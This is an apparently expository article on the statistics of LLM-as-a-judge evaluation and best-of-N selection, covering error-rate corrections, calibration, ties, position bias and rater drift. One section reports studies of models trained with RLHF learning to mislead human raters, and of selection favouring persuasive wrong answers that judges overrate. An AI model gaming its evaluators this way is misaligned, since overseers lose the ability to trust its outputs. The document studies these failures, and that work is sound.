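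With enough samples, the judge accepts at least one answer on every prompt. All the returned answers then pass, but only 66% of them are correct. Drawing more samples can't improve this, because the judge doesn't distinguish between the answers it accepts.

Could a developer recover the true accuracy from the judge's known error rates? The standard correction uses the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If a fraction $\theta$ of answers are correct, the judge accepts a fraction

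$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

For ordinary samples, $(0.41 + 0.8 - 1)/0.7 = 0.30$, the correct answer. When the same judge has picked the outputs, the estimate soon becomes impossible:

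| | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=4$ | $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned answers that the judge accepts | 41% | 65% | 88% | 99.98% |
| Returned answers that are correct | 30% | 45% | 58% | 66% |
| Accuracy according to the correction | 30% | 65% | 97% | 114% |

The correction assumes that the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers. But the system is much more likely to return a wrong answer if the judge accepts it, so by $N = 16$ the judge accepts nearly all of the wrong answers that the system returns.

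*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction partly because it stays accurate when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration and test data. That holds only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Best-of-N raises the share of correct answers, which the correction can handle, but it also changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

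Truncating impossible values to between 0 and 1 can hide the failure. Suppose a developer measures a judge's error rates on 100 correct and 100 wrong ordinary answers, and the judge then accepts all 1,000 selected outputs. Both ends of the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues recommend are above 1, so truncating them gives an accuracy of exactly 100% with no uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also sets negative estimates to zero. A negative estimate can result from ordinary sampling error when the true value is small, but it can also mean that the error rates are wrong.

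The correction can fail when the reported defect rate is low, even if nobody has selected the outputs. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking a deployed transaction agent's conversations for defects reported none in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. With no reported defects, the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

### Measuring error rates on selected outputs

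The remedy is to label some of the selected outputs and measure the judge's error rates on those. At $N = 4$, the sensitivity is 99% and the specificity is 28%, and the formula gives the correct accuracy of 58%. But the estimate is less stable because the formula's denominator has fallen from 0.70 to 0.27, so an error in the measured acceptance rate is multiplied by 3.8 instead of 1.4. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the uncertainty can increase sharply as this denominator approaches zero. At $N = 16$ it is almost zero, because the judge accepts nearly every output it has selected, so its verdict carries almost no information about whether the selected output is correct.

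The developer should then ignore the judge's verdicts and use the labels directly. If 66% of winners are correct, 200 labelled winners give an estimate with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points.

A different judge can grade the outputs if its errors are independent of the picker's. If such a judge has the same 90% and 20% acceptance rates, it accepts 66% of the winners at large $N$, and the correction also gives 66%. If it instead accepts half of the wrong answers that the picker wrongly accepted, but still only 20% of wrong answers overall, it accepts 76% of the winners and the correction gives 80%. As with the essay raters, shared errors inflate the estimate of quality.

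Even without selection, using a judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed. A judge that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must be at least about 85% accurate before Lee and colleagues' correction can give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was good enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

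A judge's error rates can also depend on features such as an answer's length. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them separately for each length range, correcting each range's estimate and then averaging. This works for selected outputs only if, within each range, the judge's error rates are the same for them as for ordinary answers, which isn't true when the same judge selected them.

### Isotonic calibration of judge scores

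For a given prompt, an accepted answer is equally likely to be correct whether it comes from a batch of one or a batch of 16, because the system chooses at random among the answers the judge accepts. A developer who finds that 66% of accepted ordinary answers are correct can therefore predict the accuracy at large $N$ without using the judge's error rates.

Isotonic calibration extends this idea from two verdicts to a range of scores. As with step scores, the developer fits a non-decreasing function, this time from the judge's score to the average reference label. If responses scoring 60, 70 and 80 have average labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, with equal numbers at each score, the function gives 0.5 to the first group and 0.65 to the other two. In the essay example, the fitted function would approach a straight line that halves each score's distance from the mean, which is the same as shrinkage.

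Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use this method to compare policies. They calibrate the judge on responses from one policy, then apply the fitted function to responses from others. An optional stage combines the score with other information, such as length, before the isotonic fit. This can also improve the choice of response, because isotonic calibration alone can only preserve the order of two responses or tie them. For example, if long answers scoring 80 have an average label of 0.6 and short answers scoring 75 have an average label of 0.7, adding length puts the short answers first.

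They tested the method on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five policies, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5 providing the reference labels. Uncalibrated scores ranked 90.9% of policy pairs correctly, compared with 91.8% after isotonic calibration and 94.4% when the fit also used length. Uncertainty estimates improved much more. Nominal 95% intervals based on raw scores never contained the true value, whereas intervals that accounted for calibration error contained it about 95% of the time. Because the reference labels came from GPT-5, the results don't show how well the method predicts human ratings.

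Landesberg and Narayan also compared isotonic calibration with the error-rate correction on 9,999 human preference pairs. Isotonic calibration had a typical error of 0.004, against 0.061 for the correction, partly because the correction reduces each score to a yes or a no. But when they changed the share of positive labels in the calibration data from about 51% to 30% or 70%, isotonic calibration was off by 0.14, while the correction's bias stayed below 0.007. The error-rate correction is therefore more suitable when the share of correct answers has changed, and isotonic calibration when answers have been selected by their score.

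Both methods can fail when prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose the policy answers half of the prompts correctly 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so 30% of samples are correct overall, as before. The judge has the same error rates on both groups. Among accepted answers, 82% are correct on the easy prompts and 33% on the hard ones. At large $N$ the system returns an accepted answer to every prompt, so its accuracy is about 58%. Calibrating on pooled ordinary samples gives an estimate of 66%, because easy prompts provide two thirds of the accepted ordinary samples but only half of the selected outputs.

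### Auditing the calibration on the winners

Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing a calibration before reusing it on a new policy. The developer labels 50 to 200 of the new policy's responses and checks whether the average difference between label and calibrated score is zero. In their experiment, a calibration fitted on the base policy passed for three other policies. It failed for one designed to give unhelpful answers, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Despite this error, the calibration still ranked that policy last.

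For this test, best-of-16 counts as a new policy even though the language model hasn't changed. In the mixed-difficulty example, the average difference is about −8 percentage points. A standard 5% significance test would detect it only 39% of the time with 100 labelled winners and 66% of the time with 200. Reporting the estimated difference and its interval is therefore better than treating a passed test as proof that the calibration works.

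The average error can also be zero because errors cancel. For example, a calibration might underestimate mediocre answers by 0.1 and overestimate the best ones by 0.1. Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing labels with scores separately in each tenth of the score range. For best-of-N, most of the labels should go to the highest-scoring tenth, because most winners come from it.

### Combining several judges

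Li (2026) argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a developer with several judges should keep the weak ones as well as the most accurate when the goal is a well-calibrated probability. The method weights each judge's vote by its accuracy on labelled examples, so a judge with accuracy $a$ adds $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$ to the log-odds of the response it prefers. A further fit then corrects the combined probability.

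Under this rule, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because its vote counts in reverse. Suppose judges with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 30% vote for A, B and A, respectively. A wins a simple majority. The weighted votes give odds of $4 \times \tfrac{3}{7} \times \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.73$ for A, a probability of 42%, so B is more likely to be better.

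The calculation assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent, given which response is better. If two identical judges with 80% accuracy both vote for A, the rule gives A a probability of 94%, although the second vote adds no information. The final fit can correct this overconfidence if the calibration data contain the same overlap between judges. But selection favours responses that several judges overrate together, so their agreement may be less reliable on selected responses than on ordinary ones.

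Li compared full panels with smaller ones on four benchmarks of labelled pairs. On RewardBench 2, calibrating all 174 reward models gave an average negative log-likelihood of 0.006 (a typical probability of about 99.4% for the correct answer), compared with 0.013 (about 98.7%) for the five most accurate. Both panels were nearly certain and nearly always right, so the result is weak evidence about cases where the judges are unsure. The calibration and test pairs were also random halves of the same data, so the comparison did not test calibration after selection.

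Without the final calibration, removing weak judges sometimes improved accuracy. A small panel may therefore be better for picking an output, and the full panel for estimating how likely that output is to be correct.

Adding raters reduces only the errors they don't share. In the essay example where half of the noise is shared, the winner's true quality is 1.25 with one rater and can't exceed 1.44 with any number of raters. With a perfect rater, it would be 1.77.

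### Choosing N or a prompt by its score

The optimizer's curse also affects the choice of settings. Suppose a developer tests five values of $N$, each with a true accuracy of 70%, on 100 prompts. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best measured accuracy would average about 75%. Testing all five settings on the same prompts makes the errors correlated, and with a correlation of 0.8, the average overestimate falls from 5.3 points to about 2.4.

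*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint on choosing between prompts, reports the same bias for prompt wording. On one task, the best of 100 prompts, chosen using 100 test items, had a measured accuracy 8.8 points too high. Pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like 1.5 to 3.5 independent candidates, so a correction that treated every prompt as independent was far too large.

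Hu and Tang studied systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The optimizer GEPA also had this problem: with 16 validation items, the reported improvement on a question-classification task was 38.8 points, but the improvement on held-out items was 19.2.

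Shrinkage removed most of the average overestimate in these systems' reported gains, but errors of up to 8.5 points remained in individual settings. All the candidates were scored on the same items, so they shared an error that comparing them couldn't reveal. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a gain of a few points.

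Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, make fuller use of a limited set of items. Their method, SIREN, takes a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly splits fresh items into two parts, using one to weight the prompts and the other to measure their accuracy. In the main experiments, the weights are proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is a prompt's score between 0 and 1, which is close to choosing a prompt at random. For prompts with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, SIREN estimates about 71%, although a developer would normally deploy the 80% prompt. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can reflect a different choice from the developer's. A lower temperature would bring it closer to the best prompt's accuracy.

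Testing on new prompts removes the luck involved in choosing a setting, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. A developer who chose $N$ by the acceptance rate of the judge in the earlier example would always prefer a larger $N$. On new prompts, the acceptance rate would stay near 100% while accuracy stayed at 66%. The final test therefore needs reference labels from a source other than the judge that picked the outputs, as well as prompts that weren't used to choose the settings.

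## Where rater behaviour violates the calibration assumptions

People and judges violate the assumptions about ordering, ties, context and error rates in ways a developer can measure. Some violations only distort the scale of the ratings, which recalibration can correct. Others remove information about which answer is better, and no function of the ratings can restore it.

### Coarse scores and ties

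A judge may use only a small fraction of the scores available to it. In the main experiment of Landesberg's 2026 study, GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

Ties invalidate the best-of-N formula. Suppose a judge gives its top mark to 40% of a policy's responses. These responses all have a calibrated reward of $u = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$. At $N = 16$, the formula $N u^{N-1}$ implies that selection multiplies their probability by 0.56. But best-of-16 almost always returns one of them, so their probability actually rises by a factor of 2.5. Increasing $N$ can't raise the factor above 2.5.

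The weights are easy to correct. If a share $a$ of reference responses scores below a tied group and a share $b$ scores at or below it, the right factor for the group is

$$\frac{b^N - a^N}{b - a}.$$

This gives 2.5 in the example. It corrects the importance weights for refitting a reward model, but it can't be used to identify the best of the tied answers.

Landesberg measured how much this matters on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Each prompt had four candidate responses: two from one Llama-3.3-70B policy, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's choices achieved.

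The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47, which many developers would accept, but recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

### Agreement between prompts and within them

The two results fit together once each score is split into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average. Selection depends only on the deviations. Prompt averages made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, while the deviations of scores and labels had a correlation of just 0.27. If $r_b$ is the correlation between the prompt averages, the overall correlation is

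$$\sqrt{0.74 \times 0.81}\; r_b + \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \times 0.27 \approx 0.41 + 0.06.$$

So 0.41 of the 0.47 came from agreement about which prompts got good answers.

The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide. With normally distributed quality and noise and no ties, it equals recovery at every $N$. A candidate whose score is $s$ standard deviations above the prompt's average has an expected quality $\rho s$ standard deviations above it, where $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation. The winner's gain is therefore $\rho$ times the gain from always picking the best candidate. Five other judges came close to this prediction on about 500 prompts:

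| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The choice of test candidates can make a weak judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at distinguishing the original four.

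It isn't clear what the reference labels measure. They came with the dataset as scores between 0 and 1, and Landesberg used them without explaining who or what produced them. One appendix treats them as human labels, but Landesberg and Narayan's similar experiment took its labels from GPT-5. A separate test on 512 mathematics problems avoids this problem because the answers are either right or wrong. The within-prompt correlation in that test was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

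Isotonic calibration had almost no effect on selection. Across the five judges, it raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Adding answer length to the fit raised recovery by 2.6 points, but the share of untied pairs that the judges ordered correctly fell by 3.7 points. Length broke ties, but often in favour of the worse answer in these data.

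### Getting an order out of tied scores

A judge that gives two answers the same score may still pick the better one when comparing them directly. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs by showing GPT-5 both answers and asking it to choose. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in this best-of-2 setting rose from 21% to 61%. Among 3,662 pairs that had tied although one answer was better according to the labels, GPT-5 chose in 98% of cases and was right in 78.5%. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with an unhelpful answer, which raise the recovery figures.

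The gain disappeared in stricter best-of-4 tests, in which the judge compared every pair of candidates. With GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, recovery fell from 26% with separate scores to 12% with comparisons, which also used 2.4 times as many tokens. With GPT-5 on 40 prompts, it fell from 80% to 69%. Both samples are small, and the paper does not explain why GPT-5's separate scores did so much better here than in the main experiment. In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery rose from 21% with separate scores to 51% with comparisons, but almost all of those prompts lacked some of the six comparisons. Developers should therefore test pairwise judging at the $N$ they will use.

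Scoring each answer several times is another way to break ties. In a test on 500 prompts, the top score was almost always tied when GPT-5 scored each answer once. Averaging five scores per answer reduced top-score ties to 29% of prompts but raised selection accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring just the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, achieved most of that gain, reaching 51.0% with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

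A finer scale helps only if the rater uses the extra levels. In Landesberg's simulation, with the judge's noise held constant, reducing a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery from 58% to 55%, and reducing it to five lowered it to 41%. Twenty levels would therefore be enough if the judge spread its scores across them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared ways of choosing among 16 candidate proofs for each of 29 problems. Averaged fine-grained scores came close to the best possible selection. They did better than methods that compared proofs with one another, and much better than accept-or-reject verdicts.

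### Errors that grow with optimization

A rater can become less reliable as optimization proceeds, either because selection favours answers the rater already overrates or because training produces more convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported the second effect in people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

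After training, the raters' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering, worse than guessing between the two possible answers, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. The models' true accuracy barely improved. On questions that both versions of the model got wrong, raters approved 41% of the answers before training and 65% after. Raters spent about as long on the later outputs as on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

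These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute the general point that optimizing for human approval rewards models for misleading people. But developers can't use the original figures to estimate how much human error to expect from a properly trained model. The figures also come from reinforcement learning, which can change the policy in ways that best-of-N cannot.

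*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence from people. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, the training and prompting methods that made language models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The experiments measured persuasion on political issues, so they don't show how well people grade answers.

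Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had a language model argue for one answer to a question, right or wrong, and used best-of-N to pick its most persuasive arguments. Stronger selection made the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, less accurate because it helped arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. When two models argued for opposing answers, selecting persuasive arguments made judges more accurate.

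Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the failure on ordinary candidates. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and also judged them. Hidden unit tests supplied the reference labels. As $N$ rose from 1 to 16, the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%, while the gap between that share and the share the judge accepted grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

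Yes-or-no verdicts could explain why accuracy stayed flat, since with them it should approach the share of accepted answers that are correct, as in the earlier 66% example and the derivation in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). In a separate check of single programs, 30% were correct, and the judge accepted 44.5% of the wrong ones. These figures and the gap Zhou reports imply that about 46% of accepted programs were correct. Best-of-16 accuracy was far lower, probably because the problems differ in difficulty, as in the earlier mixed-difficulty example.

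Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Three judges from two model families unanimously accepted 16.4% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the rate expected from independent errors. If each wrong program independently had a 16.4% chance of passing all three judges, a batch of 16 wrong programs would have a 94% chance of including at least one that passed.

A better remedy is to make the judge solve the problem before it evaluates the candidate. If its answer doesn't depend on the candidate, and it accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same one. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. On grade-school mathematics, after training had made the policy's wrong answers more convincing, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9%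 of them. When the judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the candidate throughout.

The method requires a judge that can do the task. In the programming experiment, it reduced an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap at $N = 16$ from 38 to 23 points but increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64. The method also works better on tasks with one checkable answer than on essays, where two good responses can have little in common.

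Human raters and model judges can both do better with more time or computation. Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,800 words), which is too long to read carefully in that time. The people who supplied the reference answers had no time limit. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) reports that spending more computation on evaluation reduced wrong picks, while a weaker process reward model made more of them as the number of candidates grew from 16 to 64.

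### Order of presentation and the other candidates

Pairwise judging avoids most ties, but the verdict can depend on which answer comes first or has the label A. Showing each pair again with the positions or labels swapped tests for this. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the new policy's answer always comes first, a new policy identical to the reference policy will have a measured win rate of 60%. Randomizing the order removes this bias from the average but leaves noise in each comparison. Judging every pair in both orders cancels a constant preference for one position, but it takes twice as many judgments, and pairs whose verdict flips become ties.

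Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, correct the judge's probabilities without reference labels. Let $s_0$ be the probability that the judge picks the answer labelled A. Let $s_1$ be the same probability after the two answers swap positions but keep their labels, and $s_2$ the probability after they swap labels, so that A now names the other answer. An unbiased judge would have $s_1 = s_0$ and $s_2 = 1 - s_0$. The method finds a non-decreasing function $g$ that brings the judge close to both conditions by minimizing the sum over pairs of

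$$[g(s_0) + g(s_2) - 1]^2 + [g(s_0) - g(s_1)]^2 - \lambda[g(s_0) - g(s_2)]^2.$$

The last term stops $g$ from turning every probability into 0.5.

An increasing function $g$ can't change a best-of-N winner, but it can change a judge's choice between two answers, which depends on whether a probability exceeds 0.5. Suppose the judge gives label A a probability of 0.70 when the answers are equally good. A correct $g$ maps 0.70 to 0.5. A pair with a raw probability of 0.62 then falls below 0.5, so the choice switches from A to B.

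The correction helped weak judges most. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement and is 0 at chance and 1 when perfect. Averaged over three benchmarks, it rose from 0.31 to 0.39 for Llama-3-8B but only from 0.781 to 0.785 for GPT-4o. Instructing the models to ignore order, length and labels made five of the six less consistent. A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer. On one benchmark, the correction also raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 65.3% to 67.1%.

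Human raters may also favour an answer because of its position, and swapping the answers tests for this in the same way. The swapped pair should go to a different rater, or to the same rater after a delay, because someone who remembers their first verdict may repeat it.

Order also affects judgments in longer exchanges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models debated claims about COVID-19 and climate. Seeing both sides protected model judges from being misled by a confidently wrong adviser, but GPT-4o's accuracy still depended on whether the correct side went first.

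The other answers shown to a rater can also affect an answer's rating. A developer can detect this contrast effect by having the same answer rated among weak answers and among strong ones. If the effect shifts every rating in a set by the same amount, the winner stays the same, and subtracting the set's average error corrects the scores. If a poor answer makes a similar but better one look especially good, the ranking changes. Rating each answer alone avoids this, but it may bring back the ties.

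Lower accuracy on larger sets doesn't by itself show a contrast effect. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges were worse at picking out a research agent's verified run from among four to seven flawed alternatives than from a pair with one flawed alternative. Some of this drop is inevitable, even if each run's score is unaffected by the other runs. Suppose a judge's scores have independent, normally distributed noise and rank the best run above any one flawed run 80% of the time. With five flawed runs of equal quality, the judge picks the best run only about 51% of the time.

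### Circular preferences

A Bradley-Terry reward model can't represent the circular preferences described earlier, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the system compares the three candidates one after another using these preferences and keeps the winner each time, the last candidate to enter always wins. For example, if A and B are compared first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B and C are compared first, B wins and then loses to A.

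Developers can look for cycles, in which a rater prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, by having the rater compare every pair among three answers. The observed rate needs a baseline, because random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of such triples, and even a rater with a consistent order who reverses 20% of verdicts at random would produce one in 16%. Repeating each comparison and averaging the verdicts removes the cycles caused by noise and leaves those that reflect the rater's actual preferences.

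A panel can have circular preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The panel then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century. More votes from similar raters won't remove the cycle.

A developer can still rank the answers by counting each one's wins against a fixed set of reference responses, but the ranking depends on that set. If most of the reference responses resemble B, A will rank high because it beats B; if most resemble C, B will rank high instead. When a cycle persists, someone has to decide how to weigh the criteria, for example by putting accuracy before brevity, and ask the raters to apply that rule.

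### Raters who disagree, tire or change

Raters may use the same scale differently. If two people each score eight of 16 equally promising essays, and one scores a standard deviation higher on average, the top-scoring essay comes from the more generous rater's half 88% of the time. Having each person score all the candidates for a prompt prevents this. If that isn't possible, the developer can give both people some of the same essays and subtract the difference between their averages on those essays from the more generous rater's scores.

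Disagreement about quality is harder to correct. When people judged programs for Wen and colleagues, two raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63. If this disagreement were only random error around the truth, each rater's verdicts would correlate with correctness at $\sqrt{0.63} \approx 0.79$. The actual correlation was 0.49, so the raters must have shared many mistakes. Averaging any number of such raters could raise it to at most $0.49/0.79 \approx 0.62$. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the training was realistic, but it is specific to the programs the models wrote.

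Differences in taste can look like random error. If half of the raters always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, the votes split evenly, as they would if everyone chose at random. Asking the same raters again distinguishes the two cases, because raters with consistent tastes repeat their choices. Where tastes differ, no single calibrated reward fits everyone, and the developer must choose whose preferences the system should follow or select responses separately for each group.

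Raters' scores become noisier as they tire. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and a rater's noise variance rises from 1 to 3 during a session. A score two points above average then indicates quality one point above average at the start of the session, but only half a point above at the end. Late candidates win too often because their scores vary more. The developer can randomize the order, have raters rescore a few answers later in the session, and shrink late scores more strongly toward the average. This shrinkage can change which candidate wins.

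A model judge doesn't tire, but its ratings can change with its version or prompt. When Zhou gave Llama and Mistral judges the same programs, they rejected too many with a strict prompt and accepted far too many with a lenient one. Developers should therefore keep the model version, settings and prompt the same, as Landesberg did with the model and settings.

If the provider withdraws that version of the judge, the old calibration may no longer apply. Suppose answers scoring 70 used to be correct half of the time and those scoring 80 were correct 70% of the time. If a new version adds 10 points to every score, the old calibration would predict 70% for answers that are correct half of the time. The developer can refit the calibration without collecting new labels by having the new version score the stored labelled answers. Rescoring also shows whether the new version ranks answers to each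 prompt differently. Human raters whose standards have changed can rescore old answers too, but this takes more of their time.

### What recalibration can repair

| Violation | What recalibration can repair | What needs a different remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | The importance weights for tied groups | Ordering tied answers: repeated scores, a finer scale or comparisons |
| Weak agreement within prompts | Estimates of average quality | Choosing among answers: a better rater |
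| Errors that grow with optimization | Accuracy estimates, using labelled winners | Avoiding wrong picks: more time, tools such as unit tests, or a checkable answer |
| Position or label bias | A bias that is similar across pairs | Bias that varies with the content: both orders or a stronger judge |
| Contrast with other candidates | A shift shared by the whole set | Changes in ranking: separate ratings |
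| Circular preferences | Cycles due to random errors, by averaging repeated comparisons | Lasting cycles: an explicit rule for weighing criteria |
| Different scales, tiredness or drift | Shifts in scale and known changes in noise | Changed rankings or shared mistakes: new raters or a reference check |

A better rater can be used for only some of the prompts. Landesberg simulated this on 500 prompts, using reference labels to pick the answer for a quarter of them. Selecting the prompts where the judge's top two scores were closest captured 5% of the extra gain that an ideal selection would give over a random one. Asking the judge for a 95% interval around each score and selecting the prompts with the widest intervals captured 26%. The intervals were too narrow, containing the reference label only 74% of the time, but their widths still helped identify the prompts where a better rater would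 most improve the choice of answer.
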